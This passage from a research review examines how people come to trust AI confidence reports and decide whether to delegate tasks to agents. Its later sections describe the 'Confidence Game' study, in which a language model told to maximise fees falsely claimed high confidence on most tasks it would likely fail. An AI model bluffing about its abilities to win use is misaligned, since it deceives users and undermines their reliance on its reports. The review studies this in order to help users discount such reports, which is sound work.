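Seeing outcomes can also leave people too cautious. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. Players saw 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and its confidence. The questions had invented premises, so players couldn't look them up. For each question, players decided whether the AI was right, bet up to ten cents on their decision and then learned the result. Normally the AI was right 70% of the time, with confidence between 45% and 85% on right answers and between 20% and 55%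 on wrong ones.

One group saw ten normal answers, then five wrong answers given with 70 to 100% confidence, then 45 more normal answers. These players bet about 5 cents on average and 78% of their verdicts were correct, compared with 7 cents and 89% in a group that saw only normal answers. Another group saw five right answers given with low confidence instead of the five wrong ones. Their bets fell less, but their earnings fell nearly as much.

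Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 (cents) | Average bet after question 40 (cents) | Correct verdicts up to question 40 | Correct verdicts after question 40 | Earnings per question after the errors (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 92% | 92% | 5.3 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 87% | 88% | 4.8 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 84% | 82% | 5.0 |
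| 5 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 86% | 90% | 4.0 |
| 7 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 80% | 86% | 3.7 |
| 9 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 72% | 84% | 2.9 |

A single confident error had no significant effect on bets. After five or more such errors, people gradually got better again at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the amounts they bet hardly recovered. This reduced their earnings. Because a bet won or lost the same amount, someone who is right 90% of the time earns the most on average by betting the full ten cents.

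The researchers use the bets as a measure of trust in the AI, but players were betting on their own verdicts about whether the AI was right or wrong. Low bets therefore show that players had become less sure they could tell when the AI was right, not necessarily that they thought it was inaccurate.

Some lasting caution was reasonable. In normal play, answers with confidence above 70% were never wrong. Over the whole game, players in the five-error group would on average have seen about 14 such answers that were right and five that were wrong, or about 74% correct. A player who weighted every outcome equally should still have ended the game less sure of these answers than players who never saw one fail.

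The distrust also spread between subjects. When the confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and 0.53 cents on the other. People evidently noticed where the errors occurred but also lost some trust in the system as a whole. This is sensible if one weakness causes errors in both subjects, but if the AI is still reliable in one of them, people will rely on it too little there.

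*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that in prediction tasks, people's trust generally grew as they saw that the AI was accurate. But when someone trusted the AI and it did worse than they would have alone, their trust fell on the next task and their own error increased.

### Adjusting the help to the user's current trust

If recent outcomes push trust too far in either direction, an assistant could try to compensate. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had people solve 30 problems with a simulated assistant that stated its confidence. After each problem, participants learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. Graduates answered science questions with either a calibrated assistant that was right 71% of the time or an overconfident one that was right 64% of the time. Doctors made diagnoses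 with a calibrated assistant.

People's trust ratings predicted what they did on the next problem. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason then had the assistant argue for its answer when trust was below 5, and give reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. At low trust, the supporting arguments improved accuracy by 10 to 19%. The improvement was largest with the overconfident assistant, which also produced the most moments of low trust. At high trust, the counterarguments improved accuracy by 8 to 20%. Giving the same explanations on every problem worked less well. With the overconfident assistant, people with high trust did worse when they always saw counterarguments than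 when they saw no explanation.

The researchers also tried slowing people down. When trust was high, making them wait ten seconds before their final answer reduced overreliance. When trust was low, the researchers displayed the message "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds, although the assistant was doing no extra work. The message offered reassurance but, unlike a supporting argument, gave people nothing to evaluate, and it did not improve decisions.

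These comparisons cover only moments when trust was low or high. The explanations may have changed how often people reached those states, so the groups compared may have differed in other ways. High trust is also not always a mistake, since an assistant may deserve it. The method is hard to use in practice because people must report their trust after every problem. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from past interactions instead, but none was good at identifying moments of low or high trust.

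### When nobody reveals the right answer

In all these studies of learning, people found out what was true. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when they don't in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an advisor by text message. In most conditions, the advisor was an LLM instructed to defend a particular answer. In the first four conversations, a helpful assistant always argued for the right answer and an unhelpful one for the wrong answer. In the fifth, the assistant always disagreed with the participant.

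The table shows how often participants adopted the assistant's answer in that last conversation.

| Final question | Feedback after each conversation | Helpful assistant | Unhelpful assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure of (experiments 1 and 2) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure of (experiments 1 and 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| The participant's most confident right answer (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
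| The participant's most confident right answer (experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

The third experiment is the most convincing because people were randomly assigned to receive feedback or not. With feedback, they followed the assistant that had always been right 67% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed them 38% and 48% of the time, respectively. The difference without feedback could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that the assistant that had always been wrong had lost any influence.

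Jones and colleagues varied the assistant's accuracy but not its stated confidence, so their results show whether people learn that an advisor keeps being wrong, but not whether they learn to discount a confident tone. Someone who hasn't learned the first is unlikely to learn that an advisor is wrong as often when it sounds sure as when it sounds unsure, because that requires remembering how sure each answer sounded as well as whether it was right.

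In the third experiment, everyone who followed the assistant on the last question gave up a right answer for a wrong one. The mistake was understandable for participants who had a helpful assistant and received feedback, because they had just seen the assistant be right four times out of four, while two of their own four confident answers had been wrong. An assistant's good track record is evidence that its next answer is right, but it also makes a rare error more persuasive.

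People without feedback still recognised some bad arguments. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, they adopted the assistant's answer in 81% of disagreements when it argued for the truth and in 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Yet those who had resisted false claims were no more sceptical of the assistant at the end. In the second experiment, people rated the unhelpful assistant as wrong more often than the helpful one (4.0 against 3.0 out of 7) but followed both equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

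People who don't learn whether an advisor was right can still notice how often it agrees with them. In an experiment on human judgement reported in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), people who got no feedback reported trust that followed an advisor's agreement with them, not its accuracy. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) found that a model's agreement with people on cases where they were confident affected how much they relied on it. This effect changed once people learned about the model's overall performance.

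How often an AI agrees with a user is a poor guide to how often it is right, unless the user knows the subject well. Suppose a person is right 65% of the time on yes-or-no questions and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. She will agree with 62% of the answers from an AI that is right 90% of the time, and with 56% of the answers from one that is right 70% of the time. She would need about 700 answers to tell the two apart by agreement, compared with 41 if she could see which answers were right. An expert who is right 95% of the time would need only about 55 to tell them apart by agreement. Someone who is right half the time can never do so, because she will agree with both on 50% of questions. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments were in roughly this position. They were right on about half of the questions, and the researchers made the assistant agree with them in exactly two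 of the first four conversations.

People also began with considerable trust in the AI. In the fourth experiment, the advisor was either an LLM or another participant, and everyone received feedback. LLMs that would be right half the time won 74% of disagreements in the first conversation, before they had any track record, compared with 50% for human advisors. By the last conversation, these LLMs won 55%, while LLMs that had always been right won 90%. Jones and colleagues conclude that people lose trust in LLMs more than they gain it, although the 90% suggests that a perfect record does add some trust. If people start out trusting an AI and never see whether its advice was right, they will keep trusting it, whether or not it deserves to be trusted.

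The first three experiments used students from one American university, who earned nothing for right answers and had only five short conversations. Also, few real assistants are wrong every time, but a pattern of occasional errors should be even harder to notice without feedback.

### Outcomes that come late or never

A programmer may learn within minutes that a piece of code fails its tests, but many other decisions don't produce such quick, clear feedback. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial, dietary or career advice may take a long time to appear. A job application may be rejected for reasons that have little to do with the chatbot that helped write it. Questions about history, politics or personal relationships may never have a settled answer. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that most real settings lack the immediate feedback their method assumes.

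Laboratory studies that give feedback after every question may therefore make people look better at judging AI than they are in daily life. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) raises this problem about its own user study, where participants could work out whether a model was reliable even without confidence scores. It suggests that scores could have a larger effect where users never find out whether the model was right. A larger effect would help users if the scores were accurate, but without feedback they would have little protection from inaccurate ones. In the later experiment on predicting incomes, feedback also weakened the AI's influence on users' own confidence, so that influence may be stronger when people get no feedback.

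Delay also makes it harder to match outcomes to the confidence an AI system expressed. An engineer who discovers in June that code from March was faulty may remember that an agent wrote it, but probably not whether the agent said "90%" or "70%". Without a written record, she can learn only that the agent sometimes fails.

People may also see a biased sample of outcomes. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, people were less willing to pay for feedback on a confident advisor than on an unsure one. A user who behaves this way with an AI will mostly check its unsure answers and rarely discover its confident errors, which she would learn the most from. If she checks one confident answer in ten, she will need about 410 confident answers to see 41 outcomes.

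By the time people learn how reliable an AI is, it may have changed. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5, the model in Jones and colleagues' first experiment, before their fourth, so they used GPT-5 instead. The new model flattered people much less often and made more misleading statements when it argued for a false answer. A user who had spent months learning how far to believe the old model would have had to start again with the new one.

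An organisation can collect outcomes much faster than one person can. If 50 engineers each record an agent's stated confidence on one task a day, they will have 41 tasks at "90%" within a week, even if the agent gives that figure on only a quarter of tasks. They will still have to wait for the results and add them to the record, which will apply only to similar tasks.

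## Deciding whether to delegate a whole task

Someone delegating a whole task must decide before there is any work to inspect, whereas someone taking advice can compare the answer with their own and look up the parts they doubt. A software engineer assigning a feature request to an agent, for example, can base her decision only on her experience of the agent, her view of the job and whatever the agent reports about its chances of success. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent may also act on the user's behalf, such as by booking a flight or making a payment.

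A person who rejects advice can often still find out whether it was right. But when an agent predicts it will fail at a coding task and the engineer writes the code herself instead, she never finds out if the prediction was wrong.

### What a forecast of success is worth

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents' forecasts of success on 100 programming tasks, which needed changes to four files on average. Before work began, an agent read the code, without running or changing it, and estimated the chance that an agent built on the same model would succeed. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 27% and Gemini 3 Pro 22%. Their forecasts had AUCs of 0.62, 0.64 and 0.53 respectively, where 0.5 is chance level, and with only 100 tasks none was clearly better than chance.

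Gemini's forecasts averaged 99%. An engineer who believed these forecasts and faced the payoffs from the first section would delegate every task and earn 1.2 per task on average, compared with 4.5 if she did the work herself. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) also found that every model they tested overestimated its likelihood of success, though most ranked tasks by that likelihood better than random guessing would. Only some of the models became less overconfident after experiencing failures.

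The same models were no better at predicting success when they reviewed a completed patch. Their AUCs (0.58, 0.55 and 0.51) were slightly lower than before the work began, although the differences were not significant. One agent gave a task a 45% chance of success because it lacked the name of a necessary setting. After reading a plausible patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. In mathematics, by contrast, *Beyond Calibration* found that confidence was much more informative after solving than before. Errors may be easier to spot in a finished calculation than in code that the reviewer can't run.

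Confidence reports during the work may not help the engineer decide when to step in either. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compared agents' confidence at the last step of long tasks with their average confidence over the first 70% of the work. Last-step confidence was 15 points higher than that average when the agents had succeeded and 6 points lower when they had failed, so the useful signal came after most of the work was done.

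### What people go by when they delegate

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* examined how people's beliefs about an AI and about themselves affect delegation. Its 240 American participants worked on three kinds of task with what they believed was a single AI. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time at finding grammar errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. On each of ten items per task, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer for them. They then saw both the AI's answer and the correct one, whether or not they had delegated, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time and how confident they were in themselves.

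People delegated more if they thought the AI was more accurate, and less if they were more confident in themselves. When the researchers analysed both ratings together, 10 extra points of believed AI accuracy raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, and 10 extra points of self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. The paper calls belief about the AI the main influence, but the two effects were similar in size, with 10 points of self-confidence offsetting about 8 points of belief in the AI. People weighed the two fairly sensibly, since equal changes in both ratings would cancel out exactly for someone who gave each item to whoever they thought was more likely to get it right.

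But they were much less decisive than such a person. If someone who gives the AI a 50% chance is equally likely to delegate or not, then on these figures, raising that chance to 90% would raise the probability of delegating only to about 68%. Careless ratings could account for some of this, since they make choices look less consistent than they are. The results are also correlational, because the researchers varied the AI's accuracy but did not directly vary people's beliefs.

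The AI in this experiment never stated its confidence, but the results suggest why doing so might have little effect on delegation. In Rechkemmer and Yin's speed-dating experiment, high confidence scores raised perceived accuracy by about 7 points. If perceived accuracy were related to delegation in the same way there, a 7-point increase would raise the odds of delegating by only about 14%.

People also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Those who rated the AI 10 points more accurate at the end of one task expected it to be about 3 points more accurate at the start of the next, although its accuracy on the two tasks was unrelated. Within a task, they changed their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as the evidence warranted. They also saw the AI's result every time, unlike the engineer.

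When no report is available, people seem to consider what could go wrong. Pochampally (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 students give five everyday tasks to OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent. The students insisted most on approving its actions when it handled email, which other people see and nobody can take back. They worried less about a task with higher stakes whose result they could verify. They regretted delegating when the agent acted without showing them a preview, even when they rated the outcome a success. A preview makes delegation more like getting advice, because it gives the user an answer to inspect. Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults, many of whom likewise wanted agents to do much of the work but leave the final decision to them.

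### When the AI states its confidence first

Few experiments have an AI state its confidence before a task and then let people choose whether to hand the task over. The closest is Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed's *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), in which 155 people had to get a simulated robot across a grid with hidden craters. They could steer it themselves, let it drive or abandon the route. On about half of the routes, the robot first rated its confidence in reaching the goal as "very bad", "bad", "fair", "good" or "very good". This rating came from 100 simulations of the robot driving that route for some participants and was random for others.

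Teams failed significantly less often with the simulation-based reports than with no report. They also abandoned more routes, so they may have avoided some failures only by quitting early. People's ratings of the robot's reliability and capability hardly changed, which is another case of reliance changing without a similar change in trust.

People did more of the steering themselves after "bad" or "very bad" reports than after "fair" or better ones. The payment scheme made this a reasonable cutoff. Each route started with 5 points, a failure lost them all, and each move by hand took away 0.1. Someone who could steer safely through a route of 30 moves would keep 2 points, so letting the robot drive would earn more points on average if its chance of success was above 40%. A "fair" report meant that chance was about 50%.

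But people tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate. Nobody had told them that some reports were random, and each person saw only about four, far too few to find out. The experiment therefore shows that people act on a robot's forecast and that a good forecast helps them, but not whether they would eventually ignore a worthless one. It also didn't test full delegation, because participants could watch the robot and take over at any time.

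In the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues, high confidence scores led workers to hand the decision to the AI without seeing its prediction. Taudien, Fuegener and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Users’ Mental Models for Delegation to AI*, gave some of their 560 participants an AI's certainty score, others feedback on outcomes, and others both. They report that the combination can improve delegation and joint performance, which fits the evidence on track records.

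### The rules of the Confidence Game

In all these studies, the AI gained nothing from being used. Arghal and colleagues examine what happens to confidence reports when the AI benefits from being used. In their Confidence Game, a user, like the engineer, decides whether to delegate each of a series of tasks. The AI collects a fee whenever she delegates, even if it fails.

Each task is either easy or hard for the AI. In the tested version, the AI succeeds at easy tasks 85% of the time and at hard ones 15% of the time, and it reports either "85%" or "15%" to the user. It can distinguish the two kinds of task, so its private estimates are perfectly calibrated and any false report is due to its incentives. With the fee, effort and reward the researchers chose, the user's threshold for delegating is 60%, so she would want to delegate the easy tasks and keep the hard ones.

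The user doesn't know how able the AI is or whether it is honest. Either 80% of tasks are easy for it or, if it is less able, only 20% are. An honest AI always reports the truth, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most in fees over two rounds. The user starts with a probability that the AI is able and a probability that it is honest. She revises both after every report and, if she delegates, again after seeing the result.

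### Why honesty breaks down

Suppose every AI reported its confidence honestly and the user knew it. An "85%" would then always mean an easy task, which goes wrong 15% of the time whichever AI attempts it. If the AI failed, the user would still believe it had been honest and would blame bad luck. A strategic AI with a hard task could therefore say "85%", collect the fee and lose no trust when it failed. Because that AI would gain by lying, honest reporting by everyone can't be an equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing what they do.

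In the last round, the AI has no future fees to protect, so if the user delegates only after "85%", a strategic AI always says "85%". With the figures above, she should delegate only if the report is at least 1.8 times as likely to come from an easy task as to be a bluff, meaning a claim of high confidence on a hard task.

Suppose she thinks half of all tasks are easy for the AI. If she also thinks there is a 50% chance that it is honest, she should expect it to bluff on a quarter of all tasks. An "85%" is then twice as likely to come from an easy task as from a bluff, so it means a chance of success of about 62%, and she delegates. If she thinks there is only a 30% chance that the AI is honest, an "85%" means a 56% chance of success, and she keeps the task.

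Arghal and colleagues call the first case conditional trust, in which the user delegates only after a confident report, and the second distrust, in which she never delegates. Blind trust can arise when she thinks the AI is very able but has real doubts about its honesty. In that equilibrium, she delegates after either report, because a strategic AI might say "15%" about an easy task and most tasks are easy. She therefore ignores the report, as with AI A in the first section.

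### Bluffing now or later

In the first round, the AI can lose its next fee if it bluffs and fails. If its reputation is good enough that the user would still hire it after a failure, it risks nothing by bluffing, so it bluffs on every hard task. For a given reputation for ability, this happens when the user is most confident that the AI is honest, because she then readily blames failures on bad luck.

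If one failure would end her trust, the AI compares the fee it gains now with the one it may lose later. A bluff on a hard task fails 85% of the time, so the AI bluffs on every hard task if it values the present fee at more than 85% of the next one. Below that level, it still bluffs on some. It can't stop altogether, because if it never bluffed, she would again excuse its failures as bad luck.

Low reports can also be useful to a strategic AI. If it says "15%" and the user does the task herself, she doesn't see it fail. If she expects strategic AIs always to say "85%", a "15%" also convinces her that this one is honest, which secures the next fee. In both cases the AI is telling the truth about a hard task for selfish reasons. It under-reports if it says "15%" about a task it would probably complete. This helps the AI only if the user treats a low report at least as favourably as a high one,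 which requires her to think that fewer than half of AIs are honest. Under-reporting also occurs only when the AI exaggerates on hard tasks, because otherwise the reports would keep their normal meaning.

### A language model in the AI's role

Arghal and colleagues then had gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, play the AI in the first round. They gave it the rules, its true chance of success and the user's beliefs about it. They also told it that it was able and strategic, that a strategic agent's report need not be true, and that it should maximise its fees. Over about 4,000 trials, the model claimed an 85% chance of success on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It understated its chances on fewer than 2% of easy tasks. Other versions of the prompt raised the rate of bluffing, up to 86%.

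Where the theory predicts that a strategic AI will always bluff, the model bluffed 72% of the time. It seems to have underestimated the user's trust. In situations where she was certain to delegate after a confident report, it estimated the chance at 68% on average. A model that predicted the user's decisions more accurately might bluff more.

The researchers also tested the model on real multiple-choice mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances of answering correctly. They compared the confidence it gave when asked directly with its answers in the game.

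| | Asked plainly | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82% | 86% |
| Right answers | 73% | 67% |
| Gap in confidence between right and wrong answers | 29 points | 14 points |
| Right answers when confidence was 90% or more | 87% | 74% |

The game made the model more overconfident and halved the confidence gap that helps a user tell right answers from wrong ones. Part of the increase in overconfidence came from a drop in accuracy that the researchers couldn't explain.

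To estimate the loss from bluffing, the researchers combined the model's measured bluffing in the first round with the assumption that a strategic AI always bluffs in the second. On average, a user who believed every report lost 68% of what she would have gained from an honest AI compared with having no AI. Of that loss, 71% could not be recovered even by a user who knew exactly how often the AI bluffed, because the reports no longer contained the information she needed. If an honest AI would be worth 100 to her, she would get about 32 by believing the reports and 52 by allowing for the bluffs.

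These figures are tentative because about two thirds of the loss falls in the second round, where the AI's behaviour is assumed. The calculation also assumes that less able AIs bluff as often as able ones, but a smaller test found that the model bluffed about 11 points less often when told it was less able. Greater ability reduces the harm but doesn't remove it. If every AI is strategic, a user who believes the reports loses 36% of the possible gains even when all the AIs are able, and she would be better off with no AI if fewer than 64% are able.

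The game had no human participants. Its users are ideal reasoners who revise their beliefs by the laws of probability, and even the one who believes every report reasons perfectly from that mistaken assumption. Real users could fare better or worse. The participants who changed their beliefs only half as far as they should have would forgive an AI's failures too easily, which would make bluffing safer. But players in the betting game by Dhuliawala and colleagues stayed cautious long after a run of confident errors, so bluffing them would be riskier for an AI.

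### How much to discount the report

An AI that earns a fee whenever the principal uses it may report an 85% chance of success. The table uses the game's figures to show the real chance of success behind that report, and so how far she should mark it down.

| Share of tasks that are easy for the AI | Honest AI | AI that bluffs as often as the model did | AI that always bluffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85% | 76.3% | 71% |
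| 50% | 85% | 59.6% | 50% |
| 20% | 85% | 36.3% | 29% |

The principal can't correct for bluffing by subtracting a fixed amount from the AI's stated confidence, because the right amount depends on how many of the tasks are hard for it. With the same rate of bluffing, she should subtract about 9 points if most tasks are easy for the AI and about 49 if most are hard. She should therefore start from how often the AI succeeds at similar tasks, then adjust for its report. The model reported 85% confidence on 98.3% of easy tasks and 56% of hard ones, so that report multiplies the odds that a task is easy by only about 1.8. If the AI always bluffs, its report doesn't change the odds, and she should ignore it.

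A principal should discount the AI's report less when she is unsure whether the AI is honest than when she knows it is strategic. In the middle row, if she knows she has the bluffing AI, its report is worth 59.6%, just below her 60% threshold, so she should keep the task. If she thinks the AI is equally likely to be honest or bluffing, the report is worth about 70%, and she should delegate.

A low confidence estimate needs hardly any adjustment. The model gave an estimate of 15% 26 times as often for a hard task as for an easy one, so even when 80% of tasks are easy, that estimate corresponds to about a 24% chance of success. An adviser that benefits from being used has little reason to understate its chances, so its doubts are more believable than its confidence. This advice depends on under-reporting being rare, as it was with this model.

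It also helps that the user can observe this kind of exaggeration, because she delegates after confident reports and sees how the tasks turn out. A few dozen outcomes would show whether a reported "85%" is accurate or the true figure is 60%. But a strategic AI's record can mislead her about its future behavior. In the game, the AI may bluff less while it still needs her trust, then bluff every time in the last round. The language model also bluffed more when the prompt put more weight on the present fee. A user about to change supplier, or to hand over one unusually large job, should rely less on a good record of confident reports.

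All this follows from paying the AI for being used, whether or not it succeeds. Arghal and colleagues argue that such an incentive can arise unintentionally, because training models on users' approval can produce flattery and deception. Their experiment doesn't show that commercial agents inflate their confidence to win work, and the coding agents studied by Kaddour and colleagues were overconfident without any fee. The cause of overconfidence doesn't matter for a single decision, because the principal can calculate the discount the same way, from how often the agent sounds sure before successes and before failures.

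The cause matters more to someone who can change the terms, which users in the game can't do. Rewarding the AI only for success wouldn't stop it from bluffing, because even a 15% chance of a reward is better than none. It would also have to lose something by failing. Suppose it gains 4 for a success and loses 6 for a failure. It then benefits from being used only when its chance of success is above 60%, which is also when the user wants to delegate, so it has no reason to bluff in a single round.

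An organisation can at least avoid basing an AI's authority on its stated confidence. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) proposes blending an AI's recommendation with one from an independently tested process. The AI's share of the decision depends mainly on outside evidence of its reliability, and its stated confidence is recorded separately. Dixon tested this method in simulations and on historical market data, not with people. The method also requires a second recommendation, which a company often has for an investment decision but the engineer doesn't have for a feature that nobody has written yet.
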